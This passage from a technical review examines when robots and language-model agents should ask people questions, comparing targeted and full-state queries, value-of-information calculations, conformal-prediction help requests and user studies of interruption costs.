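The planner did not account for the person's effort. A full-state query also takes one time step, so a robot that could choose between the two kinds of question would have had no reason to prefer the targeted one. The person had less to report because the designers allowed only narrow questions and each one delayed the robot.

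### Trials with a robot arm

Hoelscher and colleagues also tested targeted queries on a real robot arm, with four paper boxes of different sizes. The height limit was 1, and the robot could ask one question per attempt. Before each attempt, a user specified how high the smallest box, which was blue, had to be in the finished tower. They ran ten trials for each of the four possible heights.

For these trials, the planner maximized the probability of meeting the user's requirements instead of the expected reward. In each simulated run, it gives every time step a 1 if all the requirements that apply at that step are met, and a 0 otherwise. It then multiplies these values, so one violation makes the whole run count as a failure. The average over many runs estimates the probability of success. The user sets a maximum number of steps instead of a discount factor, so the robot isn't penalized for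 asking a question as long as it can still finish in time.

Hölscher describes one attempt in which the weights were arranged so that the robot needed the maximum number of actions. The robot put the red box on the foundation, where it stayed, and then removed it to make room for another test. It used its only question to ask about the green box. Next it tried the yellow box, which fell. It now knew where the yellow box's weight was, so it placed the box correctly and finished the tower.

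The robot built the required tower in most of the trials. When more boxes had to stand on top of the small blue one, it succeeded less often, took more steps and asked its question more often. Hölscher attributes the failures to several causes. The paper boxes toppled easily, and the tracking system sometimes confused them when the arm blocked the cameras. The physics model also ignored the weight of the paper, so it sometimes predicted a fall when the real box stayed in place.

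All the robot-arm trials used targeted queries. They show that a real robot can use the answers, but only the simulations compare targeted queries with full-state queries.

### Untested assumptions about people

The assumption that the person always answers correctly matters most when the height limit is low, because a single wrong answer can end the attempt. With a limit of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, asking about a box multiplies the value of the finished tower by 0.9, while testing the box multiplies it by 0.855 on average. If every wrong answer ended the attempt, asking would be better than testing only if the person were right more than 95% of the time. Hoelscher and colleagues note that their model could allow for mistakes. Hölscher left them out because estimating people's error rates would have required many earlier experiments or a system that learned them over time.

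The experiments also measured the burden on people only by the number of questions. If someone has to open a box to answer, most of the effort may be in opening it, and a robot that asks about two boxes instead of five saves the person work. If the person already knows where all the weights are, the main burden may be stopping to answer each question. Hoelscher and colleagues did not test either possibility.

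Koert, one of the paper's authors, later tested several methods with people who had used robots little or not at all (*Interactive Machine Learning for Assistive Robots*, 2020). One part examined which ways of giving input people preferred while a robot learned to carry out a sequence of steps, and how well they accepted the robot rejecting their advice. These results don't address how much of the state a robot should ask people to describe.

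Research on identifying objects suggests that asking about attributes can take fewer questions than asking about objects one at a time. In *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022), a robot must find out which of several objects a person wants. One planner only points at objects and asks about each in turn. Another first asks about attributes such as colour or location, which can rule out several objects at once. The planner with attribute questions chose the right object 92.69% of the time and asked 1.71 questions on average, the highest accuracy and fewest questions of the three POMDP planners compared.

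## Other narrow questions, and finding out without asking

A targeted query works well in the box task because a coin can lie in only a few places, so the person only has to pick one. Other facts are harder to reduce to a few choices. For example, someone who glimpses a car on a security camera may know that it is north of a farm, but not exactly where. A robot can also ask what it should do or what the person wants, or it can try to find the answer itself. These approaches all spare people from describing the full state, but some require a different kind of knowledge.

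### Yes/no questions about places

In *HARPS*, a simulated drone searches one square kilometre for a target that can drive on the roads or walk anywhere. The drone starts with only a rough map. A remote operator, who sees parts of the area through cameras, draws regions on the map and labels them, for example "Farm". Every new region gives the drone more questions to ask, such as whether the target is near the farm or north of it. The operator can answer yes, no or "I don't know".

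"North of the farm" has no sharp boundary, so the observation function treats it as a matter of degree. The software simplifies each drawing to a polygon, in one case reducing 661 points to four corners. For every spot on the map, it calculates how likely a person is to describe that spot as near the region, or as north, south, east or west of it. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in any of three places, which a person would call "north of the farm" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the person answers yes, Bayes' rule gives the three places probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, so none is ruled out.

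The designers also fix the operator's accuracy and availability in advance. The model spreads the chance of a mistake evenly over all the wrong answers, even though people confuse east with northeast more easily than with west. The chance of getting no answer is the same wherever the target is, so silence leaves the drone's belief unchanged. The drone still loses 1 point for asking, compared with a reward of 100 points for catching the target.

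The drone can ask while it flies. This saves time, but the planner has to consider every move together with every question. Ten moves and 20 questions make 210 combinations, including the ten moves made without a question.

Thirty-six people, most of them with no experience of drones, each helped a drone search for a target in three searches of up to 15 minutes. In one search they could only answer the drone's questions, in another they could only volunteer statements, such as that the target was inside the mountains, and in the third they could do both. The drone caught the target in 19 of 40 searches on its own, 28 of 36 with questions only, 32 of 36 with volunteered statements only, and 35 of 36 with both.

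Yes/no questions therefore helped people without special training contribute, but volunteered statements did at least as well. This may be partly because an operator who spots the target can report it at once instead of waiting for the drone to ask about the right place. However, the two conditions differed by only four searches, and the significance tests compared each condition only with the drone on its own.

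Participants answered 57% of the drone's questions on average, and some found the questions hard to notice. At that rate, an answer has to be worth more than about 1.75 points to justify the 1-point penalty for asking. More accurate participants tended to catch the target sooner, although accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation in time. How often participants answered made no clear difference to the time.

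Too many regions may also make planning harder. Participants drew between one and 14 regions. Three of the four searches with the most regions failed, with the drone repeating the same routes.

One participant gave the drone false information to steer it away from a town it kept flying towards. The participant wanted to tell the drone where to go, but the interface accepted only statements about the target.

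### Asking for the right action

A *policy query* asks for this kind of advice. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, designed it for a robot that does not know its planning model. Besides the state, the robot is unsure what its actions do, how reliable its sensors are and which outcomes the user values, so even a perfect description of the state would not be enough for it to decide what to do.

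They also point out that the techniques designers use to shrink a model often produce states that make little sense to users. Someone talking to a voice-controlled robot may find it easier to confirm that it should go to the coffee machine than to type out exactly what they just said.

The robot decides whether to ask as follows:

1. It draws a sample of possible models that fit its experience so far, and solves each one.
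2. For each action, it works out how much worse that action is than the best one in each model, and averages these losses over the models. The result is the *Bayes risk* of the action.
3. If even the least risky action has an expected loss greater than the query cost, it asks the expert what to do. Otherwise it acts.
4. After an answer, it gives less weight to models that would have recommended something else.

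For example, suppose two models are equally plausible. Turning left loses nothing in the first model and 6 points in the second. Turning right loses 4 points in the first and nothing in the second. The average losses are 3 and 2, so turning right is less risky. If asking a question loses 1 point, the robot should ask, but if it loses 3, the robot should turn right without asking.

To answer well, the expert has to know everything the robot has done and observed, as well as how its surroundings work. The best action depends on what the robot knows, and the expert may know more. In a standard test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or listen first. An expert who can see the tiger might recommend opening the left door straight away, but an agent that has heard nothing should listen first. If the agent assumed the expert's advice was right given what the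 agent itself knows, it could conclude that opening a door without listening is fairly safe.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore stress that the question should show how uncertain the robot is, for example by listing possible actions with its confidence in each. Even then, answering well takes more understanding than reporting where a coin is.

The answers teach the robot about its model, which does not change. Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove that the robot will ask only a finite number of questions, however long it runs.

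They tested the method on six benchmark problems with two to 26 states. No people took part, and a program with a near-optimal solution to the true model played the expert. The robot that could ask performed fairly steadily from the start and generally asked less as it learned. Its final reward was higher than that of a robot that never asked, by 60 points in the tiger problem and 125 points in a grid navigation problem. In problems larger than the grid, learning what the user values from policy queries alone started to become intractable.

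### Short lists of options

A robot can make a question about actions easier to answer by offering a few choices. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, KnowNo, in which a large language model plans the robot's next step. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot can ask which one the person means.

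The language model suggests four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score. Language models can be confident and wrong, so the robot cannot take these scores at face value. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers:

1. The designers collect a calibration set, for example 400 situations, and label the right option in each.
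2. They choose a success rate, such as 85%, and find the highest threshold that the right option's score reached in at least 341 of the 400 situations. The number is 85% of 401, rounded up.
3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. If one option is left, it carries it out. If there are several, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the scores are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, the robot asks the person to choose between the first two options. If they are 0.85, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, it carries out the first one without asking.

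The list will then contain the right option at least 85% of the time, on average over possible calibration sets, as long as new situations come from the same mix as the examples. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they could have drawn. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot has to ask more often. In a kitchen task, it asked in 67% of situations with the language model PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last two options regardless of their content.

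In kitchen trials with a real robot, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked. A simpler method, which adds options until their combined score reaches a set level, needed to ask in 81% of situations to match KnowNo's success rate.

The lists were short, but the robot still asked often. In another task, where a robot arm sorted food according to a person's preferences, the average list had 1.72 options, and the robot asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. Conformal prediction keeps the average list short but does not minimize the number of interruptions, which Ren and colleagues suggest as future work. Someone also has to label the examples beforehand, which took about four hours for 400 examples of multi-step tasks.

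KnowNo mostly asks people about their intentions. Its language model receives a written description of the objects, and the guarantee depends on that description being correct. Ren and colleagues note that their setup does not consider people making mistakes or supplying information about what the robot observes. In the box task, asking a person to choose from a list of possible placements would be a roundabout way to learn where a coin is, because the person would have to open the box, find the coin and then work out which placement keeps the tower standing.

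Later systems try to ask less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce scores that lead to shorter lists, so the robot needs help less often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses a weakness of conformal prediction, which can compensate for poor scores only by keeping more options, and this makes the robot ask too often. A model first lists what the person might intend, such as putting a block in the left or the right hole, and gives each possibility a probability. The method also describes in words what the robot's planned motions would lead to, and compares these likely results with the possible intentions. The robot then asked for help less often, and the lists still usually contained the right answer.

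*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of related methods, also lists work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of a planner's uncertainty. A user can settle an ambiguous instruction by saying what they meant, but may have no better idea than the robot how to do a difficult task.

### Questions about intentions under a daily limit

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated household robot that helps people over several days, each divided into 12 hourly steps. At each step, the robot sees part of what the person is doing and guesses first what they intend, then which task or object they need help with. It can ask a question at either point until it reaches a daily limit, after which it has to rely on its guesses. Hölscher's stacking system has a similar limit on questions per attempt.

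The robot asks about the person's intentions and needs rather than for facts about the room. The answers come from a simulated person who always reveals the true intention or need.

In the main version of PACT, the robot learns when to ask from rewards that depend on whether its guess would have been good enough. Here c is the cost of a question:

| Robot's choice | Its guess is right | Its guess is wrong |
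|---|---|---|
| Act on the guess | 1 | −1 |
| Ask first | −c | 1 − c |

If the guess is right with probability p, acting earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − p − c. Considering one decision at a time, the robot should therefore ask only if p is below (2 − c) ÷ 3, which is 60% when the cost is 0.2. Even if questions cost nothing, the cutoff rises only to about 67%, because the robot earns nothing for asking when its guess was right. The rewards therefore discourage questions by more than the stated cost, whereas a value-of-information calculation would always favor a free question that might prevent a mistake.

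He and colleagues also propose a measure that divides the robot's accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6, the same as one that is right 90% of the time but asks a question every other step. Every question counts the same, whether it concerns a broad intention or a particular object. He and colleagues suggest weighting the two kinds differently in future work.

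In their simulations, versions of the robot that could ask questions were generally better at identifying the help a person needed than versions that could not. One version, which followed written instructions with a couple of examples, was highly accurate but asked the most questions. The version trained with the rewards above was also very accurate and asked fewer. It often asked many questions at first and fewer once it had a history to draw on.

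PACT learns whether to ask at two fixed points, so the order of its questions is set in advance. A robot could also learn what to ask for. Khanh Nguyen, Yonatan Bisk and Hal Daumé III proposed a framework for learning to ask people for information that is useful in context. *Good Time to Ask* (2022), which studies robots that learn when to ask for help with navigation, cites this framework. The navigation system in *Ask When It Pays* also chooses among several kinds of question.

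### Trying instead of asking

A robot may not need to ask at all if it can test a property itself. Exploratory stacking is one example, and Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, extend the idea to four other properties that a camera often cannot reveal:

| Property | How the robot tests it | What it does if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object can move | pushes it slightly | leaves it in place |
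| Whether a pen has ink | draws on paper and looks for a mark | puts the pen back |
| Whether a drawer opens | pulls the handle | leaves the object for that drawer on the table |
| Whether a container is empty | weighs it while picking it up | pours out the contents first |

Their planner records each property as unknown, tested positive or tested negative, rather than as a probability, and plans as if every unknown property will turn out well. To tidy a mug onto a mat, for example, it plans to push the mug, pick it up and put it down. It includes the push because the robot may pick up only objects it has found to be movable. The robot therefore tests only properties that matter for its task, just as a good targeted query covers only those properties.

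A test can also change the situation. Pushing a mug to see whether it moves may shift it, so the robot's planned grasp no longer fits. The robot then keeps the parts of its plan that still work and looks for a short sequence of actions to reach them from its current position.

In simulation, this method completed 152 of 160 trials, and a version that replanned from scratch after each mismatch completed 145. The difference was largest in the harder container task, where this method completed 19 of 20 trials and the other version completed 13. In the 12 trials of that task that both completed, this method took 128 seconds on average, compared with 367 for the other version. Yuan and Holladay also demonstrated the movability and pen tests on a real robot arm.

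They did not compare testing with asking. A person who knows which drawer is locked could save the robot a failed pull, but the planner cannot weigh a question against a test. It also treats every test result as certain. The real robot records an object as immovable if it pushes with more than 10 newtons of force and the object doesn't move, so it could misclassify a heavy object that a person would push harder. Some tests are also too risky to try, such as stacking a box when any fall ends the attempt.

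### Letting a vision-language model answer first

Many other properties are visible, and the difficulty is interpreting the image. A *vision-language model*, which can answer written questions about pictures, can answer some of the questions a robot would otherwise ask a person.

*Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that looks for a particular object, such as one of several pictures in a house. The user can say "Find the picture" without describing it in advance. When the robot sees a picture, a language model writes questions about its details, and a vision-language model answers them from the camera image. The robot waits for these answers before deciding whether to move on, stop because it has found the right picture, or ask the user something.

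The vision-language model identifies what is in front of the robot, so the user doesn't need to describe the robot's surroundings. The user helps specify the goal by saying what the wanted picture looks like.

To catch unreliable answers, the system asks the vision-language model to check each detail with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and looks at the probability it assigns to each reply. It then calculates an uncertainty score:

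u = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) ÷ log 3

The score is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one reply and 1 if it assigns equal probability to all three. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.36, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.86. The system leaves out details that score above a set threshold. This removes uncertain answers but keeps wrong ones given with high confidence.

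Taioli and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark of 1,649 searches, each with an average of five similar objects that the user did not want. The system found the right object more often, and by more efficient routes, than earlier methods trained for the task. The researchers assume that the user knows every detail of the object and answers truthfully.

Vision-language models can make basic mistakes. In *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025), some of the robot's failures began when the model mistook an apple for a tomato or detected an object that was not there. *SkillWrapper* (2025) checked a model's answers against the true state in two robot experiments and found that accuracy varied by property and was poor for some. Overall, the individual answers were right much more often than the resulting plans succeeded, partly because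 a single wrong value can make a plan fail.

One of the *SkillWrapper* experiments had 11 true-or-false facts to check. If a vision-language model were right about each fact 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 11 right only 57% of the time. Such a model is therefore much less reliable at filling in the full state than its accuracy on single questions suggests. If the next action depends on only one of the facts, the robot can ask the model about that one alone, with a 5% chance of error.

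A planner can allow for such errors by treating the model's answers as evidence rather than fact. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) has the model give a probability for each property and combines these into a belief over states. The planner then looks for a plan that is likely to work. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) also uses such models to judge uncertain properties. Its planner can treat a property as unknown and have the robot gather more information, such as by looking again, before it acts.

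A robot could use the same probabilities to decide when to ask a person, but only if they are reliable. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested how well vision-language models predict what a person is about to do from the first moments of a movement. Models that ranked the possible actions better did not necessarily give more reliable confidence estimates. A designer who switches to a more accurate model may therefore have to readjust the threshold for asking, or the robot could stop asking in cases where it is still often wrong.

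A better model also cannot see what the camera cannot, such as a coin inside a closed box.

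## When each kind of question is worth its cost: a worked example

If a robot cannot find out a fact for itself, it has to decide whether the answer is worth a person's effort. The following invented example shows how the kind of question affects this decision, using numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

A robot has to move three closed containers. Their probabilities of being full of liquid are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, independently of one another. If the robot carries a full container at normal speed, the liquid spills, which incurs a penalty of 10. Carrying a container carefully prevents a spill but takes longer, which incurs a penalty of 2 whether or not the container is full.

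If a container is full with probability p, carrying it normally has an expected cost of 10p and carrying it carefully has a cost of 2, so the robot picks whichever is lower. If the robot knows whether the container is full, it needs to be careful only when it is, for an expected cost of 2p. Knowing this is therefore worth min(10p, 2) − 2p.

| Container | Probability that it is full | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost if the robot knows | Value of knowing |
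|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

An answer about container 2 is more useful, even though the robot is less sure about container 1. Without answers, the robot's best option is to carry both carefully. Learning that either one is empty saves 2, and container 2 has an 80% chance of being empty, compared with 50% for container 1. A robot that chose questions by how unsure it was would ask about container 1 first.

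Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested language-model assistants on ambiguous requests from simulated users. With one model, assistants that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as one that used the value of information, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

Suppose we subtract 0.5 from the value of each answer for the effort of reporting that property. Targeted queries about containers 1 and 2 then have a net value of 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6. The robot should not ask about container 3, because that answer is worth only 0.4. A full-state query covers all three containers and has a net value of 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is almost as good.

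### How an expensive question leads to silence

Now suppose the state also includes twenty properties irrelevant to the task, such as whether the dishwasher is running. A full-state query now costs 11.5 but is still worth only 3, so a robot limited to full-state queries never asks. Its expected cost is 4.5, while a robot that can make targeted queries has an expected cost of 2.9, including the person's effort.

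The silent robot would not annoy anyone with questions. People would only see it carry the first two containers slowly, although on average 1.3 of the two are empty. A burdensome question format can therefore fail in two ways. If the designer sets the query cost too low, the robot asks and annoys people. If the designer sets it realistically, the robot stays silent and does its task less well, so a lack of complaints about its questions is poor evidence that the format suits the people around it.

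In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents had to identify an animal or a patient's illness by asking questions. When each question took 0.01 off the score, an agent that weighed the value of every question against this penalty scored 8.64. When the penalty was 0.20, the best strategy was to ask nothing, which scored 0 because an agent that asks nothing almost never identifies the right animal or illness. The agent that weighed each question still asked too many and scored −0.96.

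### Interruptions and combined questions

Stopping to listen to a robot takes effort even if the answer is short. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate these costs in a model of several software agents that share one person. They charge once for interrupting the person with a question and again for the answer. Adding a cost of 1 per interruption to the container example changes which question is best:

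| What the robot asks about | Value of the answers | Cost of answering | Cost of interruptions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container 2 only | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Containers 1 and 2, in two questions | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Containers 1 and 2, in one question | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The full state, with 3 properties | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The full state, with 23 properties | 3.0 | 11.5 | 1 | −9.5 |

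With three properties, the full-state query is now much better than two separate questions. It saves one interruption, and the extra report costs only 0.1 more than it is worth, so the full-state query is better whenever an interruption costs more than 0.1. Each irrelevant property added to the state raises this threshold by 0.5. Full-state queries therefore work best when the state is small, most of its properties matter and interruptions are costly.

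A combined question about containers 1 and 2 is better still, because it saves the same interruption without asking for a report that is worth less than its cost. A full-state query can match the best combined question only if every property is worth reporting, which would be true here if each report cost 0.3 instead of 0.5.

This assumes that two questions are no harder to answer together than apart. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that allows for a difference. Every question from a language-model agent adds 1 to the person's effort, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is not worth asking. A second language model scores both, and one of the criteria for readability is whether the message contains one request or several. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, people agreed with the measure 75%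 of the time about which took more effort. In the container example, if combining the two questions added more than 0.5 to the person's effort, the robot should ask about container 2 alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested limits on the number of questions. In simulated customer service, a limit of one to three questions reduced the cost to the user by 36–73% while the agents kept 86–94% of their reward. If a robot chooses its own question format, such a limit could lead it to ask larger questions, since a question about 23 properties counts the same as a question about one. The extra charges only partly correct this. They can raise a question's cost to at most three times that of the simplest question, but in the container example the 23-property query costs more than eight times as much as a question about one container.

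The cost to assign to an interruption also depends on how it is measured. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke et al., 2023), 30 people walked to a workstation while remembering ten words, and a robot asked them where they were going. The questions had almost no effect on how many words they remembered, which suggests a cost close to zero. But participants rated the robot as less helpful than in a first trial without questions. They also found it more distracting when it asked the open question "What station are you going to?", while yes/no questions made no significant difference.

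Wang and colleagues show that an agent can be better off asking early if it has other work to do while it waits for an answer. The robot with the containers could ask about the first two and carry the third in the meantime, since it would carry that one at normal speed anyway.

### Errors in long answers

So far, every answer has been correct. Suppose instead that each answer is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others. Two answers are then both correct about 90% of the time, but 23 answers are all correct only about 31% of the time.

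The long report would contain 1.15 mistakes on average, but 1.0 of these would be harmless because they would concern the twenty irrelevant properties. Mistakes about the containers do matter. If the person says that a full container is empty, the robot spills the liquid, which costs 8 more than carrying it carefully, whereas if the person says that an empty container is full, the robot wastes only 2.

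Allowing for these mistakes lowers the value of the answers about containers 1 and 2 from 2.6 to 2.19. After subtracting 1 for the interruption and 0.5 for each answer, the combined question still gains 0.19. The value of a full report on the three containers falls from 3.0 to 2.475, so a full-state query now loses 0.025 and the robot should not make it.

Mistakes about irrelevant facts can still cause trouble if the planner treats the report as certain, as the oracle models do. Suppose the person wrongly says that the dishwasher is running, and the robot later sees that it is off. The robot has already given every state in which the dishwasher is off a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability. Planning models that treat people as unreliable avoid this by allowing some probability that the person is wrong.

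### When the values do not add up

The example can add the values 1.0, 1.6 and 0.4 because the robot makes a separate decision about each container, the costs of those decisions add up, and learning about one container reveals nothing about the others. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves that adding a separate decision of this kind never lowers the value of any piece of information. The information's total value is the sum of its values for each decision.

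If the facts are related, adding the values of separate answers can give too high a total. Suppose two containers are each full with probability 0.5, but someone fills them from the same jug, so either both are full or both are empty. An answer about either one settles both decisions and is worth 2.0. A second answer then adds nothing, so the two together are worth 2.0, not 4.0. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, who gains less from checking a barometer after seeing that the sky is cloudy.

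The sum of the answers' separate values can also be too low. Suppose the robot carries two containers at opposite ends of a tray, and at normal speed the tray tips over if exactly one of them is full. Each is full with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Tipping costs 10, and carrying the tray carefully, which prevents tipping, costs 4. Without answers, the robot carries the tray carefully, because at normal speed it would tip half the time, at an average cost of 5. Learning about one container leaves the chance of tipping at 50%, so either answer alone is worth nothing. Both answers together tell the robot whether it needs to be careful, which reduces the average cost from 4 to 2. The pair is therefore worth 2. At 0.5 per answer, the robot should ask for both if it can combine the questions into one interruption that costs less than 1.

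*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses the same logical pattern to show that two observations can be decisive together even when neither is useful alone. Unreliable answers can have a similar effect. Suppose people are right only 75% of the time about container 1. If one person says it is empty, the probability that it is full falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and carrying it carefully is still the better choice. If a second person independently agrees, the probability falls to 0.1, and the robot can carry it normally. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) describes this as needing several observations to become convinced that a change of action is right.

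These cases cause problems for methods that judge one question at a time. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), for example, a robot stops asking about a person's preferences when no single question is worth its cost. With the tray, this rule would stop the robot before its first question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method also looks only one question ahead. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) offers a partial remedy for diagnostic systems by checking whether some groups of observations are worth their cost together when no single observation is.

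Agents that share a person can also delay one another with their questions. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately is always optimal. Their method calculates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% lower than those of three common rules for when to ask.

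### Using the value of information to plan faster

In longer tasks, a planner has to consider far too many beliefs for anyone to compare every option by hand. Value of Information Monte Carlo Planning (VOIMCP), a planner by Laouar and colleagues, uses the value of information to decide where to spend computing time. Here the term means how much the robot gains from planning a different response to each possible observation, not the value of asking a person a question.

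VOIMCP gives the planner two versions of each action. They have the same effects and rewards, but one branches on every possible observation and the other ignores them. In the earlier example with 810,000 histories over four steps, never branching would leave only 10,000. The planner estimates the reward of both versions by simulating possible futures, then lowers its estimate for the branching version by a small percentage. It therefore tends to branch only where observations seem to raise the reward by more than that percentage. Laouar and colleagues prove that the most reward the robot can lose this way grows in proportion to the percentage.

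Laouar and colleagues tested VOIMCP in three simulated tasks: tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and tagging a moving target with about 1.5 million possible sensor readings. It earned more on average than three other planners in every task. One of these ignored all observations, and VOIMCP branched less and looked further ahead than the other two. A planner that favored observations expected to reduce uncertainty did worst, and in two of the tasks it did worse than the planner that ignored all observations. Laouar and colleagues suggest that it may have pursued information with no bearing on the reward, much like a robot that asks about container 1 first.

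VOIMCP would help only partly with full-state queries. A report on 23 yes/no properties has more than eight million possible answers, but only eight combinations matter for the three containers. At each point, the planner can either distinguish all the answers or ignore them all, so it cannot group the answers into those eight combinations. VOIMCP also saves computing time, not human effort, so the designer would still have to include a cost for each question.

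## What answering costs people who are not experts

In the container example, reporting a property cost 0.5 and an interruption cost 1, but these were convenient numbers, not measurements. Studies of people answering questions from robots and software agents give some idea of the real costs. None of them had non-experts describe a full state and compared this with targeted queries, so the claim by Hoelscher and colleagues that complete answers are too cumbersome remains untested. The studies do cover separate parts of the work of answering, which can involve five things:

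| Part of the work | In the box task | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the question | seeing that the arm is pointing at a box | the number of questions |
| Understanding the robot's terms | knowing what the robot means by the position of the weight | the number of different kinds of property |
| Finding out the fact | opening the box | the number of properties |
| Expressing the answer | clicking on the place where the coin is | the number of properties, and how exact the answer must be |
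| Returning to one's own work | remembering what one was doing | the number of questions |

Let i be the effort of handling one interruption, which covers noticing the question and returning to work afterwards. Let r be the effort of finding out and reporting one coin's position. If the robot needs two of the five positions, two targeted queries take 2i + 2r and a full-state query takes i + 5r, so the targeted queries are less work if i is less than 3r.

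Having to open each box makes r large, which favors targeted queries. But the calculation rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the tenth interruption is no more burdensome than the first, and that people recover from a long answer as easily as from a short one.

### Short questions that people stopped answering

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, watched eight volunteers use a handheld computer to drive a small robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour each. They triggered some of the robot's questions by feeding it false sensor readings or secretly stopping its motors. They took notes and repeatedly asked the volunteers to explain their actions, so the study describes people's reactions in detail but does not measure workload.

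The robot asked about one thing in each question, such as whether it could drive through a gap, how fast it should go or at what temperature it should stop. An indicator on the screen blinked when a question was waiting. The user had to notice it, tap to open the question and enter a reply, and could not drive in the meantime. Some users put off answering for a long time when the driving was difficult, while others stopped what they were doing to reply. Some questions expired before anyone saw them. One user who had missed several said she would have answered right away if she had noticed the indicator.

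The robot could also ask the same question several times. It stopped and asked for a new limit whenever its battery voltage fell below the set limit, and the voltage went up and down as it drove, especially when it turned on the spot. One user compared this to spam. When he saw the indicator blink, he assumed it was the same question and ignored it. Another user was asked about the temperature, a gap and the driving speed in quick succession. He said he was tired of answering, and he ignored the robot until it refused to move without a reply.

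Some users changed their answers to avoid further questions. When the robot asked at what temperature it should stop, two of them set the limit as high as possible so that it would not bother them again. A third raised it only slightly and expected to hear from the robot later. In most planning models, an answer has a fixed chance of being right, however many questions came before it. In Gao and colleagues' model, questions can wear people down, which is closer to what happened here.

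Only three users in the group had experience of remote driving. One of them called the questions very technical and said that people need to know something about robotics to answer them. Another wanted more detail when the robot asked "Can I drive through?", because the accompanying camera image did not make clear what the robot would drive through. Every question in the study was about as narrow as a targeted query, so people may fail to understand even narrow questions, or may stop answering them.

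Fong and colleagues used a questionnaire to divide the volunteers into novices and experts. The two groups performed similarly, although the experts also had to steer through a narrow doorway. The experts were less satisfied, mainly because they grew tired of answering. The questions particularly helped novices understand what problems the robot had run into. Eight people are too few to settle whether questions tire non-experts most, but their reactions don't suggest that they do.

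### Harder questions or more of them

*The Effects of an Agent’s Clarifying Questioning Behavior During Task-guidance and Collaboration* (Venkatakrishnan, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) varied the difficulty and number of questions in a virtual-reality experiment. In it, 54 people sorted virtual cubes onto eight numbered shelves. A software agent with a voice but no body told them which shelf to use, sometimes after asking about the shapes printed on the cube.

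Each participant received questions of only one difficulty. An easy question was "Is there a star on the object?", a medium one was how many stars there were, and a hard one was how many more squares than stars there were. Everyone sorted 30 cubes with a question about every fifth cube, 30 with a question about every third, and 30 with a question about every cube. After a wrong answer, the agent asked another question of the same difficulty.

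Participants then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Average mental demand was 21 out of 100 for easy questions, 26 for medium ones and 52 for hard ones. It rose from 26 to 31 and then 41 as the questions became more frequent. The differences between easy and medium questions, and between the two lower frequencies, were not statistically significant.

The combinations of question number and difficulty are more useful for deciding how to divide up a large question. Participants found ten hard questions more effort to answer than 30 easy ones. With only six questions in a round, hard questions did not make them significantly more frustrated than easy ones. Completion times were also similar for six hard questions and 30 easy ones.

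Participants could ignore the agent and look up the right shelf in a large manual on the wall, but most never did. Among those who did, the estimated probability of using the manual rose from 24% with easy questions to 59% with hard ones, a barely significant difference. How often the agent asked questions made no significant difference. The manual was inconvenient, so people with an easier alternative might give up on an agent sooner.

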